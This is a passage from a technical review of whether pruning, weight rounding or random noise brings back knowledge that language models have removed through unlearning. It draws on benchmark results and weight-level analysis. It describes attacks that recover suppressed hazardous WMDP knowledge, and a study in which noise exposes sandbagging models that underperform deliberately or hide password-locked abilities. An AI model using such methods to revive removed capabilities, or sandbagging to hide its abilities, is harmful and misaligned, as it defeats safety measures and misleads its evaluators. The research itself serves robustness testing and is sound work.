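A more basic problem with all of these numbers is that Wang and colleagues describe the order of pruning and unlearning in two ways. When they discuss the TOFU results and the Baghdad example, they say they pruned models after unlearning. But they define their problem as unlearning a model that has already been pruned, and both their explanation for the decline and their proposed remedy assume this order. If the pruned rows come from models that were pruned first, a biology score of 0.35 means that unlearning worked less well on a pruned model.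 Pruning would not have brought any answers back, because the model had not yet unlearned them. Judging by the paper's wording, the rows without the remedy probably come from models pruned after unlearning, but the ambiguity makes the WMDP and MUSE results weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table.

### Two further tests with Wanda

*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs unlearned text by comparing a model's weights and predictions before and after unlearning. To test whether compression would weaken the attack, the paper used Wanda to prune a Llama 2 7B model that had already unlearned passages from MUSE with NPO. It then measured the pruned model's perplexity on those passages. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well.

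| Share pruned | Perplexity on unlearned text | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.07 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 17.50 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 13.58 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 5.07 | 0.20 |

Pruning half the weights cut perplexity from 16 to 5, roughly tripling the probability of each token. *TRACE* takes this to mean that heavy pruning compromises unlearning. Damage to the model is an unlikely cause, since it normally makes predictions worse. But perplexity could also fall without the model remembering the passages. NPO lowers the probability of particular passages, possibly below what a model that had never read them would assign. Pruning may have removed only this extra suppression, leaving the model as good at predicting these articles as any other news story. The pruning test doesn't include perplexity for the original model or a retrained one, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.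 It also has no utility figure.

Pruning still made the attack less effective. The overlap between the reconstructed passages and the true ones fell from 0.96 to 0.64 at 50% pruning. The attack searches for text to which the unlearned model assigns much lower probability than the original does, and pruning reduced that difference.

In a larger test, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used Wanda to prune 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only at one level, 15% of the weights. The versions came from eight unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU, and from different stages of each unlearning run. Pruning was one of eleven attacks used to try to raise the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning attacks worked especially well, often recovering more than 30 percentage points within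 16 training steps.

Models that gained more from pruning also tended to gain more from attacks that change only the prompt, including one that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the research team. Pruning therefore seems to exploit some weaknesses that a user could also exploit without access to the weights. Che and colleagues caution that the 65 models are not independent, since many are checkpoints from the same run, and they treat the correlation as descriptive.

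Measuring recovery only at 15% pruning can be misleading. In the 8B project, recovery under magnitude pruning was near the halfway point at 15% for GradDiff and RMU, and slightly more or less pruning would have given a very different result. SimNPO had hardly recovered at 15%, but it recovered almost completely at 30%.

### Why the results differ

The two student projects used the same score, so the score can't explain why their results differ. SimNPO is the only unlearning method that both projects tested with pruning. With 10% of weights pruned, recovery was 3% or less in both projects. With 30% pruned, it was 94% in the 8B model and no more than 3% in the 1B model.

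Model size could explain much of this, since small models tolerate less pruning. Wang and colleagues repeated their TOFU tests on smaller Llama models. After magnitude pruning of half the weights on the 10% forget set, utility was between 0.28 and 0.56 for the 8B models, between 0.09 and 0.28 for the 3B models, and 0.01 for all the 1B models. Recovery requires enough pruning to undo the unlearning but not so much that the facts become unusable. If smaller models need about as much pruning to undo the unlearning but break with less, the range that allows recovery narrows and may disappear. NPO's narrow peak in the 1B project fits this explanation.

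The 1B project's check for damaged models would not have caught the problem. The author discarded a result only if utility had fallen to 0.01 or less, so a model that had lost most of its abilities at 30% pruning would still have counted as working. The post gives no utility figures showing how much the models had lost by then.

Model size is probably not the whole explanation, though. Rounding the 1B models' weights to 4 bits left their utility intact, yet it recovered almost nothing from SimNPO and IdkDPO. This suggests that the unlearning runs differed. The 8B project trained its own unlearned models, while the 1B project downloaded them, and neither write-up lists the learning rates or the number of training steps. Those settings determine how far unlearning moves the weights, and a larger update is harder to cancel.

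The score before pruning does not reliably predict how well unlearning will hold. In the 1B project, the method that had unlearned the least before pruning also showed the most recovery. But in the 8B project, where all three models started below the retrained model's 0.104, the answers returned first in GradDiff, which had suppressed them most thoroughly. SimNPO started with the highest score of the three and resisted recovery the longest.

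#### Two tests of GradDiff on an 8B model

The two most similar tests both apply magnitude pruning to a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, unlearned with GradDiff on TOFU's 10% forget set. The 8B project found 94% recovery at 30% pruning, while Wang and colleagues found 31% at 50%. They used different scores, but these can be roughly compared. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so an average answer probability of 0.938 means that the model's first choice is wrong for at most about 12% of the answer tokens. Exact memorization, one of the four parts of the Memorization Score, is then at least 0.88. Even if the other three parts took the values that raise the score most, the Memorization Score could not exceed 0.36. Wang and colleagues measured 0.42, above that limit, so their pruned model had recovered less.

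The higher pruning rate may be the reason. Pruning may have damaged the GradDiff model even though its utility barely changed in that test (0.57 to 0.56). The same pruning lowered utility by 0.16 to 0.48 for the other three methods. GradDiff had itself lowered utility from 0.70 to 0.57, and in the 8B project pruning restored nearly all the utility that GradDiff had removed. So here pruning may have raised utility by undoing the unlearning and lowered it about as much by deleting half the model's weights. In that case, recovery may have been much higher at 20% or 30% pruning and then declined.

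Wang and colleagues varied the sparsity for NPO, SatImp and UNDIAL, but they plotted only the aggregate of the Memorization Score and utility, so the plot doesn't show how recovery alone changes with sparsity.

#### NPO on different benchmarks

The results for NPO differ even within one paper. After half the weights were pruned, NPO showed no recovery on TOFU but closed 29% of the gap on the News questions and 33% on the Books questions. Damage from pruning is again a plausible explanation, since the TOFU model lost a third of its utility, while the News and Books models lost about 15% of their score on the retain set. Any answers that returned on TOFU may have been lost again along with other knowledge. But the benchmarks also used different models, so the difference may have nothing to do with the material.

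Pruning the same share of weights also doesn't disturb the model equally in every test. In the 8B project, magnitude pruning restored most of the GradDiff and RMU answers at 20%. In *TRACE*, Wanda hardly changed NPO's perplexity at 30% but changed it greatly at 50%. Wanda removes weights that affect the layer's output less, so it may need to prune a larger share to disrupt the forgetting. None of these tests reports how far pruning moved the weights relative to the unlearning update, which would put them on a common scale.

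The best first step toward resolving this would be to prune the 8B project's GradDiff model, along with the original and retrained models, in steps of 5% up to 50%, and record each part of the Memorization Score separately. If the pruned original stays near 0.99 up to 20% and falls steeply by 50%, the 8B project and the paper may have measured two points on the same peaked curve. If the original has not fallen much by 50% and the unlearned model stays close to it, the amount of pruning can't explain the difference, and the training settings become the most likely explanation.

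## Why would deleting small weights cancel the unlearning?

Since θ_u = θ_0 + δ, a pruned unlearned model splits into two parts:

M ⊙ θ_u = M ⊙ θ_0 + M ⊙ δ

The pruned unlearned model equals the original model, pruned with the same mask, plus whatever part of the unlearning update δ survives pruning. A suppressed answer returns if the original model can still give it after losing those weights and the rest of δ is too weak to suppress it.

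A toy case with six weights and invented numbers shows why it matters which weights unlearning changes. Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the weights add up to more than zero. Unlearning can lower the sum from 0.08 to −0.04 by subtracting 0.03 from each of the four small weights or 0.06 from each of the two large ones.

| | Original | Update on small weights | Update on large weights |
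|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights | 0.30, −0.25 | 0.30, −0.25 | 0.24, −0.31 |
| Small weights | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.04 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 |
| Sum | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Sum after zeroing the four smallest | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Pruning restores the answer if the update changed only the small weights, because it deletes the whole update. An update to the large weights remains after pruning, so the answer stays suppressed. The original model must also be able to produce the answer without its small weights. If its large weights were 0.30 and −0.32, its sum would be above zero only because of the small weights, and pruning would destroy the answer with or without unlearning.

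In a real model the update consists of billions of tiny changes, and losing some of them at random may not matter much. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, deleted random entries from ordinary fine-tuning updates and scaled up the rest to compensate. Deleting nine tenths of the entries in one reinforcement-learning update of a 1B model removed only about 2% of the update's effect on the model's predictions. Updates from supervised fine-tuning were much less robust, and none of the updates tested came from unlearning. But if unlearning updates are similarly redundant, deleting a random fifth of one, without scaling up the rest, would weaken it by roughly a fifth. That would not by itself explain almost complete recovery at 20% pruning, unless a very small step back toward the original weights is enough to undo the forgetting.

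### Do the largest changes fall on the smallest weights?

The 8B project looked for that explanation in the weights. Its author subtracted the original model's weights from those of each unlearned model, then calculated what share of the most-changed weights were also among the smallest 10% by absolute value. If the changes were unrelated to weight size, that share would be 10%. The table shows the actual share divided by 10%, with the average change per weight in parentheses, in units of 0.00001. MLP layers process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens.

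| Layer type | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, down-projection | 7.6 (2.5) | 5.2 (5.4) | 2.3 (1.7) |
| MLP, gate and up-projection | 5.8 (2.3) | 5.7 (5.2) | 2.5 (1.4) |
| Attention, inputs | 2.9 (2.4) | 6.1 (4.9) | 1.9 (1.3) |
| Attention, output | 6.9 (2.8) | 4.8 (5.7) | 2.1 (1.7) |

In GradDiff's down-projections, 76% of the most-changed weights are among the smallest tenth of weights. The author concludes that pruning reverses unlearning by removing the weights responsible for it.

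But the overlap alone does not predict the recovery curves. RMU has the lowest overlap in every type of layer, yet it recovered almost completely at 20% pruning. SimNPO's overlap is about as high as GradDiff's, but it recovered far less at 20% pruning. GradDiff closed only 16% of the gap at 10% pruning, which deletes the weights where its largest changes cluster.

Part of that last discrepancy comes from the scale. On a logarithmic scale, GradDiff's rise from 0.028 to 0.187 covers 53% of the distance to the original, compared with 23% for RMU and 10% for SimNPO. So the first tenth of the weights did account for much of GradDiff's suppression, even though the answers were still improbable.

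The size of the update probably matters too. A crude estimate of how much of it survives 10% pruning is the average change multiplied by the share of most-changed weights outside the smallest tenth. For the down-projections this gives 0.6 for GradDiff, 1.3 for RMU and 2.6 for SimNPO, in the table's units, and the three methods reached half recovery in the same order. Three of the four layer types give this order (in the attention inputs, RMU comes out lowest). But three methods would match the order by chance one time in six, and the write-up doesn't give the number of weights counted as "most changed". RMU's average may also be about ten times too low for the layers it changed, if the author updated only three of the model's 32.

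Two hybrid models would give a much cleaner test:

- θ_0 + M ⊙ δ keeps all the original weights and deletes only the part of the update that sits on small weights. If the answers return here, the missing part of the update is the cause.
- M ⊙ θ_0 + δ deletes the small original weights and keeps the whole update. If the answers return here, pruning has disturbed the parts of the network through which the update worked.

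Anyone with the original model could build both hybrids from the published unlearned models, without any further training.

### The rounding hypothesis

The number format used in training is one possible reason unlearning would change small weights most. None of the studies of rounding below tested this hypothesis on unlearned models.

Many training runs store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. The gap between neighboring bf16 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0000076 near 0.001 to about 0.00012 near 0.02. A training step of 0.00001, a common learning rate for unlearning, is larger than the gap at 0.001, so a weight of that size moves, but it is less than half the gap at 0.02, so rounding returns a weight of that size to its old value. The lost steps don't add up, because each new step starts from the same unchanged value.

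*Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) described this loss of small updates. With Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, the loss becomes a cutoff by weight size because their typical steps depend on the learning rate and hardly at all on the scale of the gradient. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that the cutoff doesn't apply to plain gradient descent, where the step grows with the gradient.

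*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) measured losses of 96% to 99.95% of all updates in models that control robots. A step of 0.00001 can't change any weight above about 0.004, which rules out 88% of the trained weights in one model. Even more updates were lost because most steps are smaller than the learning rate. Shiromani calculated that in a small language model, about 90% of the weights could never move at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 36% to 46% could never move at 0.00005.

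Rounding of this kind could explain two odd results in the 8B project: GradDiff's sudden recovery between 10% and 20% pruning, and the nearly equal scores of all three methods at 30%. Suppose unlearning changed only the weights smaller than 0.004 in magnitude, and that these make up a fifth of the model, as they would in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.016. Pruning 20% of the weights would then delete the entire update, making the pruned unlearned model identical to the pruned original.

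RMU doesn't fit this explanation well. If its changes were spread evenly over all the weights that could move, an overlap of 2.3 would mean that about 43% of the weights could move, compared with 13% for GradDiff. A higher learning rate might explain the difference, but then much of RMU's update should have survived 20% pruning, and the suppressed answers should not have recovered as they did. SimNPO would also need larger steps, because its answers stayed mostly suppressed at 20% pruning.

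Wang and colleagues' results also limit how widely the hypothesis can apply. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. If rounding had confined their updates to weights below 0.004, and most of the model's weights are larger than that, pruning the smallest half would have deleted every update and left four nearly identical models. But the four pruned 8B models differed widely in utility. If these models were pruned after unlearning, a good part of each update must have been to larger weights. So a difference in training precision might explain why the 8B project and Wang and colleagues got such different results for GradDiff.

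#### Which precision did the training use?

Rounding blocks small steps only if the optimizer updates bf16 weights directly. Many setups also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, add up the small steps there, and use bf16 only for the calculations. Singh found that with a master copy, at most 0.2% of weights stayed unchanged in a step. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) describes the master copy as typical, whereas Shiromani calls training without one a common default. OpenUnlearning's baseline runs on TOFU used DeepSpeed, a training library that normally keeps a master copy. The 8B project used the OpenUnlearning framework, but its write-up doesn't mention DeepSpeed or the precision of the weights.

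A recipe's configuration may not show whether training keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights. Singh at first classified one popular recipe as safe from its code, then ran it and found 97% of the trained weights in bf16 with no such copy. The training loss is also of little help, because it falls with or without the copy.

Even with a master copy, saving the finished model in bf16 rounds every weight once. Shiromani repeated a preference-training stage of a released 1B model with a 32-bit master copy. Saving the result in bf16 returned 48% of the weights to their starting values, but changed the update's measured effect relative to its size by only 3%. Rounding once at the end acts on the sum of all the steps, so it loses less than rounding after each step. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to rounding because it repeatedly saves the weights for the copy of the model that generates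 text. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the saved weights changed per step at a learning rate of 0.000001, while the master copy kept changing.

Comparing the 8B project's GradDiff model with its original would test the hypothesis directly. If the run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and no master copy, almost no weight above 0.004 should differ between them. If many do, rounding can't explain the overlap.

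#### A rival explanation

Fine-tuning may change small weights more than large ones for reasons unrelated to rounding. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tracked weights and gradients while fine-tuning a language model, BERT, and an image model, ViT-Large. Large gradients tended to fall on small weights in both models, and in the image model this pattern was stronger than in training from scratch. They suggest that large weights hold features from the original training that need little change for a new task. But the match is loose, since some of the largest 0.001% of gradients in the image model fell outside the smallest 10% of weights.

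Large gradients also don't necessarily cause large changes under Adam, which evens out differences in gradient size between weights. A weight moves far if its gradient keeps the same sign, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of gradient sizes doesn't show whether small weights have steadier gradients. If gradients are the cause, the changes should shrink gradually as weights get larger. Rounding would produce a sharp cutoff, so the same comparison of the two models could distinguish between the explanations.

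### Wang and colleagues' explanation

Wang and colleagues put the weaker unlearning down to lost capacity. Their argument uses Fisher information. For each weight i, F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the forget-set answers, so it is high if a small change to the weight changes those answers a lot. When unlearning changes the weights by Δθ, the model's predictions on the forget set shift by approximately

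½ · Σ F_i · Δθ_i²

measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Weights that pruning has set to zero must stay at zero, so unlearning can't use them. Wang and colleagues define the capacity loss as the pruned weights' share of the total Fisher information. If half the weights are gone and they held 70% of the total, unlearning has lost 70% of its capacity.

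Their remedy, Sparsity-Aware Unlearning (SAU), starts from a pruned model. In a step called gradient masking, it restricts updates to the 30% of surviving weights in each layer with the largest squared gradients on the forget set. It then multiplies the gradient of each of those weights by a factor slightly above 1, which grows with the weight's own score and with the total score of the pruned weights in the layer. Wang and colleagues call this redistribution, since the surviving weights are meant to compensate for the pruned ones.

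On WMDP, SAU lowered the pruned GradDiff model's biology score from 0.35 to 0.29 and raised its general-knowledge score from 0.35 to 0.42. But redistribution probably explains little of this. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so a constant factor on the gradient largely cancels out. Redistribution's factor should therefore have almost no effect unless the code applies it after this division. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that on TOFU redistribution raised GradDiff's utility from 0.47 to 0.62 and lowered its Memorization Score from 0.52 to 0.48. They again misread the lower Memorization Score as better forgetting.

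#### Does the argument cover pruning after unlearning?

The capacity argument doesn't explain why pruning an unlearned model would cancel the unlearning. It concerns a model that is already sparse, in which unlearning has fewer weights to work with. When someone prunes a model after unlearning, every weight was available during unlearning. The effect then depends on how much of the finished update pruning removes, which depends on where δ is large as well as on where F_i is large. Two updates to the same model could have the same capacity loss under the same mask, and pruning could delete one and leave the other intact, as in the toy case.

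The formula also treats each weight separately, which may miss most of what an update does. Because it squares every change, it gives the same result whatever the signs of the changes. Shiromani tested how much the signs matter by randomizing them in released updates while keeping the sizes of the changes. This shrank the effect on the model's predictions by a factor of roughly 500 to 10,000 for updates from preference training, and by a factor of about 3 for supervised fine-tuning. Unlearning updates could behave differently from both, but NPO is adapted from preference training, so the formula could be far off for NPO.

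SAU unlearns a model after pruning, so the pruning can't delete any of its update. If the older methods were applied before pruning, SAU may do better simply because of the order. Running plain GradDiff or NPO on an already pruned model would show how much SAU's masking adds.

### Pruning before unlearning

In image classifiers, pruning first made unlearning work better. Jia, Liu and colleagues proposed this order in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), three years before Wang and colleagues wrote that no one had studied how sparsity and unlearning interact. Jia and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between a model that has unlearned one example by gradient ascent and a model retrained without it. The bound depends on how far training has moved the weights that remain, so it shrinks as more weights are pruned. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller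 error, but pruning also helped in their experiments, where they made ResNet-18, a small image classifier, forget one class of CIFAR-10 images at a time. As sparsity rose, several approximate methods came closer to retraining, and simple fine-tuning on the remaining images improved markedly above 90% sparsity.

This seems to contradict the capacity argument, but an image classifier with ten classes may have more spare weights than a language model, so removing some would interfere less with unlearning. The classifier could lose a large share of its weights with no drop in test accuracy, while magnitude pruning of half the weights greatly reduced the utility of most of Wang and colleagues' language models.

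Jia and colleagues also found that the choice of mask affects unlearning. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and pruning, gave the most accurate sparse models but did not help unlearning. They attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the examples to forget. A mask can therefore carry information about the forget set even though it contains only zeros and ones.

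### When pruning is the unlearning method

In some image generators, the mask does reveal what was removed. Some methods make a diffusion model forget a concept, such as churches, by zeroing the weights most closely tied to it, so deleting weights causes the forgetting instead of undoing it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) presents an attack that estimates the deleted weights from the positions of the zeros and the pattern of the surviving weights, without training data or the original weights. The attack got over 70% of the deleted weights' signs right and raised the average recognition rate of the erased concepts from 8% to 54%.

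To test whether a weight's sign or magnitude matters more, the same work gave the attacker only the original signs or only the original magnitudes. Across twelve kinds of objects, a classifier recognized the object in 93% of the original model's images and 9% after the erasure. Restoring the correct signs with random magnitudes gave 67%, while the correct magnitudes with random signs gave 6%, no better than leaving the weights at zero. That agrees with Shiromani's finding that an update can lose nearly all its effect when its signs are scrambled. As a defense, *Roots Beneath the Cut* replaces the zeros with small random numbers, which hides where the deleted weights were. Against this defense, the attack raised average recognition to at most 11%.

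## Does random noise in the weights bring unlearned answers back?

No one appears to have published a recovery curve for random noise in the weights of an unlearned language model. The usual stress tests change the weights in other ways. Dorna and colleagues used relearning and 4-bit rounding, as did Lee and colleagues on their 150 unlearned models. Lang and colleagues used relearning to represent deliberate tampering and rounding to represent accidental damage. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, both on the forgotten subject and on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics.

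This gap in the research is surprising, because adding noise requires no data, no training and no access to the original model. We can use geometry and basic calculus to work out what to expect from such a test. In the closest experiments, researchers added noise to the weights of models that had not undergone unlearning, or to the activations of unlearned models.

### Why noise rarely cancels the update

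Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and unlearning changed each of them by 0.00002 (assumed values). The update δ then has a length of 0.00002 × √8,000,000,000, or about 1.8. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.00002 in each weight has almost exactly the same length. But the noise spreads equally in all directions, so its component along any fixed line, including the line back to the original model, also has standard deviation σ. A typical draw therefore moves the model about 0.00002 toward or away from the original, while undoing the update requires moving it about 1.8 toward the original.

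Stronger noise barely changes this. For a typical draw to cancel half the update, σ would have to be 0.9, dozens of times the size of a typical weight. Repeated draws don't help much either. Even the best of a million draws at σ = 0.00002 would move the weights a distance of only about 0.0001 toward the original.

Noise could still revive an answer without undoing δ if it changed the model's output in the right way. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one answer, which measures how the loss responds to each weight. To a first approximation, noise changes that loss by g·ε, which is typically σ‖g‖ in size. The unlearning update was built from similar gradients, so it should align with g much better than a random direction would. Even if the cosine between δ and g were 0.01, δ would change the loss by 0.018‖g‖, about 900 times as much as noise of the same length. Noise would typically need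 a σ of about 0.018 to match that change, which is roughly as large as the weights.

Fine-tuning on unrelated material disturbs a model much more strongly than adding random noise to its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. The examples contained no forgotten answers, but the training still followed gradients. Gradients change the model's output far more efficiently than a random shift does, so we can't use this result to predict what noise would do.

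### What noise does to the average loss

If the slope is too weak a lever, noise can still act through curvature. Let L be the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, the average negative log-probability of the correct answers. It is high after unlearning and falls if answers return, so it runs in the opposite direction to the forget loss that unlearning minimizes. Close to θ_u,

L(θ_u + ε) ≈ L(θ_u) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

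where g is now the gradient of L and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Over many draws, g·ε averages to zero because positive and negative shifts are equally likely. In the last term, the product ε_i ε_j averages to zero for two different weights and to σ² for a weight paired with itself. Only the diagonal entries of H remain:

E[L(θ_u + ε)] ≈ L(θ_u) + (σ²/2) tr H

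The trace, tr H, is the sum of those diagonal entries and measures the total curvature over all directions. Small noise lowers the average loss only if the trace is negative. That would be true if unlearning had left the model on something like a hilltop of L, where L falls in most directions. In a valley, noise raises the average loss and makes the answers less likely.

Gradient ascent raises L, so it could reach a local maximum, but unlearning usually stops before then, and the trace of H also includes curvature in the billions of directions in which the weights hardly moved. The form of the loss doesn't determine the sign of the trace either. H is the sum of two parts. The first comes from converting token scores into probabilities, and its curvature is never negative in any direction. The second comes from how the token scores themselves curve as the weights change, and it is weighted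 by the model's prediction errors. When a model predicts well, these errors are small, so the first part dominates and the trace is positive. An unlearned model gets the forgotten answers badly wrong, so the second part can be large, and it can have either sign.

An experimenter can measure the trace without training anything, by adding each draw once and subtracting it once. The slope terms cancel, which leaves

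tr H ≈ average of [L(θ_u + ε) + L(θ_u − ε) − 2L(θ_u)] / σ²

The approximation holds only while σ is small enough that H stays about the same over the range of the noise. Recovery at large σ is therefore possible even where the trace is positive. If doubling σ doesn't quadruple the average shift in the loss, σ is too large for the formula to apply. The formula also averages over questions, so it can hide a few answers that return while the others become less likely.

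Individual draws of noise can differ a lot from the average. The slope term has a typical size of σ‖g‖, while the average shift grows with σ², so the slope term dominates when σ is very small. About half of all draws will then lower the loss and half will raise it, whatever the sign of the trace. An attacker who can recognize a right answer could try many draws and keep one that produces it.

#### When probability rises and the loss doesn't

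Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging losses. If a single answer has probability p, noise changes its average probability by about

(σ²/2) · p · (‖g‖² − tr H)

with g and H taken for that answer's loss. The average probability can therefore rise when the trace is positive, as long as the trace is smaller than ‖g‖².

In an example with invented numbers, a token's score is 4 below its only rival's, which gives it a probability of 0.018. Half the noise draws raise its score by 2 relative to the rival's, and half lower it by 2. The probability becomes 0.119 or 0.0025, and the average is 0.061, more than three times the starting value. The average loss, however, rises slightly, from 4.02 to 4.06. The average probability rises only because of the shape of the curve that connects scores to probabilities, not because any memory has returned, so noise tests need the retrained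 model with noise added as a control. Average log-probability is also a safer measure here than average probability.

### Choosing the strength of the noise

Adding noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight disturbs some layers much more than others. The noise randomly shifts each of a layer's output values by about σ‖x‖, where x is the input that the weights multiply. The output values themselves are about w‖x‖ in size, where w is the root mean square of the layer's weights, as long as those weights behave roughly like random numbers. The relative change in the output is therefore about σ/w. With σ = 0.001, that is 5% in a layer where w is 0.02 and 20% in a layer where w is 0.005. Setting σ = c·w for each layer, with the same c everywhere, gives every layer the same relative disturbance.

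A mathematical bound quoted by Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, uses the same ratio. For a plain stack of layers, the relative change in the output is at most a constant times

(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2) ··· (1 + r_L) − 1

where r_k is the length of the change in layer k divided by the length of that layer's weights, and L is here the number of layers. If each of 32 layers changes by 1%, this expression is 0.37, so small disturbances can compound. The constant depends on the network and may be very large, and the bound covers a simpler design than a language model's, so it supports the scaling rule better than it predicts damage.

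The noise can instead be scaled to the unlearning update, with σ equal to c times the typical change in each layer. This tests whether the forgetting survives a random shift about as large as the one that produced it. If RMU changed only three of a model's 32 layers, the other 29 get no noise.

#### How much noise a network tolerates

Alkhatib and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the weights of five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. None of the networks had unlearned anything. They tried eight values of σ between 0.0005 and 0.1, and for each network they reported the smallest value that lowered accuracy on 5,000 images by at least ten percentage points.

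| Network | σ | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.2% | 31.7% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 77.0% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.5% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.7% | 40.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.8% | 19.7% |

The amount of noise a network tolerates varies by a factor of about 20, so a σ that suits one model may not suit another. Accuracy also drops sharply once the noise passes the tolerated level. RepVGG-A2 lost less than ten points at σ = 0.001 and almost all its accuracy at 0.002. If an unlearned model behaved like this, even a sweep that doubled σ at each step could miss a peak in recovery. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

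In another test, the same researchers reversed the signs of some weights in the first layer only. The change was never more than 2% of the length of the full weight vector, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points. A change that is small relative to the whole network can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if it is concentrated in one layer.

Even the lowest σ in the table, 0.001, is far larger than the unlearning updates in the 8B project, which changed each weight by less than 0.00006 on average. If language models tolerate noise about as well as these classifiers, an experimenter could test many noise levels that are much larger than the update but still leave the model working.

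Adding noise the same size as the rounding error could also help show whether rounding revives answers by erasing δ or merely by shifting the weights. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.06 to 0.06 (invented values). Rounding them to sixteen evenly spaced grid points, 0.008 apart, produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0023 would disturb the weights about as much without erasing δ, so answers that returned only under rounding would suggest that erasing δ revived them.

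### Weight noise and deliberately hidden abilities

Random weight noise has revealed suppressed abilities in models that had not gone through unlearning. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested models that underperformed because a prompt told them to, or because fine-tuning had hidden an ability behind a password. They tried values of σ up to 0.01, with five random draws of noise at each value, and recorded the best score. When a prompt told Llama 3 8B to do badly on MMLU, noise raised its score to 1.45 times the starting value, compared with 1.06 times without that instruction. The σ that worked best in one such test was 0.0012, about 60 times the change per weight in the 8-billion-weight example above.

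Part of the gain on multiple-choice tests may come from guessing. A model that picks wrong answers on purpose can score below 25%, and noise that makes its choices random would raise its score to about 25%. But scores also rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where guessing doesn't help. The Llama model told to do badly reached a best score of 1.80 times its starting value, compared with 1.14 times for the control.

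The password-locked models are the closer parallel to unlearning, because training suppressed their abilities. Noise tripled one such model's score on WMDP. But training a password-locked model has to preserve the ability, since the model must still show it when given the password, and unlearning has no such requirement. These experiments show that noise can break the mechanism suppressing an ability before it breaks the ability itself, but not that unlearning leaves an ability intact enough for this to happen.

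Noise also did little to restore the mathematical ability that a password-locked model was hiding. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes adding random noise to the model's activations. When the model always chose its most likely token, the noise did not improve its results. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors improved them slightly, on only 32 problems. The post suggests that long, complex behaviors are especially hard to recover this way, which is plausible because noise can disrupt any step of a long solution.

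### Random noise in the activations of unlearned models

Noise in the weights affects the output through the activations, so experiments that disturb an unlearned model's activations are the nearest substitute for a direct test. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compared a learned direction with random ones. Its models had unlearned two of TOFU's authors by learning to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers. To find the learned direction, the researchers trained a second model to unlearn different authors and measured how its activations differed from the original model's. They then subtracted this difference from the first unlearned model's activations at three consecutive layers, which recovered about half the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B.

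The random directions produced only small and inconsistent gains, even though the pushes were large. Each push was half as long as the activation itself for English and Chinese questions, and 0.8 times as long for the other languages. Random directions are also much more likely to succeed in the activations than in the weights. An activation has a few thousand entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. For noise in 8 billion weights, the cosine is typically about 0.00001.

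The comparison somewhat favors the learned direction. The experimenters tuned the strength of the push on the forget set to work best for the learned direction, then used the same strength for the random ones, which might have done better with a weaker push. Weight noise also differs from a random push at a few layers, because it disturbs every layer at once and shifts different inputs differently. Still, the result gives some reason to expect at most a modest recovery from weight noise.

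#### An audit that uses noisy questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, used noise to look for traces of forgotten facts. Their method, ActPert, adds random noise to the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent the forgotten person's or character's name in a question. It runs several noisy versions of the question through the model and averages their activations. It then takes the difference between the activations for the clean question and this average, and adds it to the model's activations while the model writes its answer.

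They added noise of varying strength to the weights of a Llama 2 7B model that had learned and then unlearned part of TOFU. The table shows the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. Before unlearning, the overlap was 0.726 on the 1% forget set's questions and 0.732 on the 5% set's.

| Unlearning method and forget set | No noise | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Highest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
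| Gradient ascent, 1% | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.435 | 0.302 | 42% |
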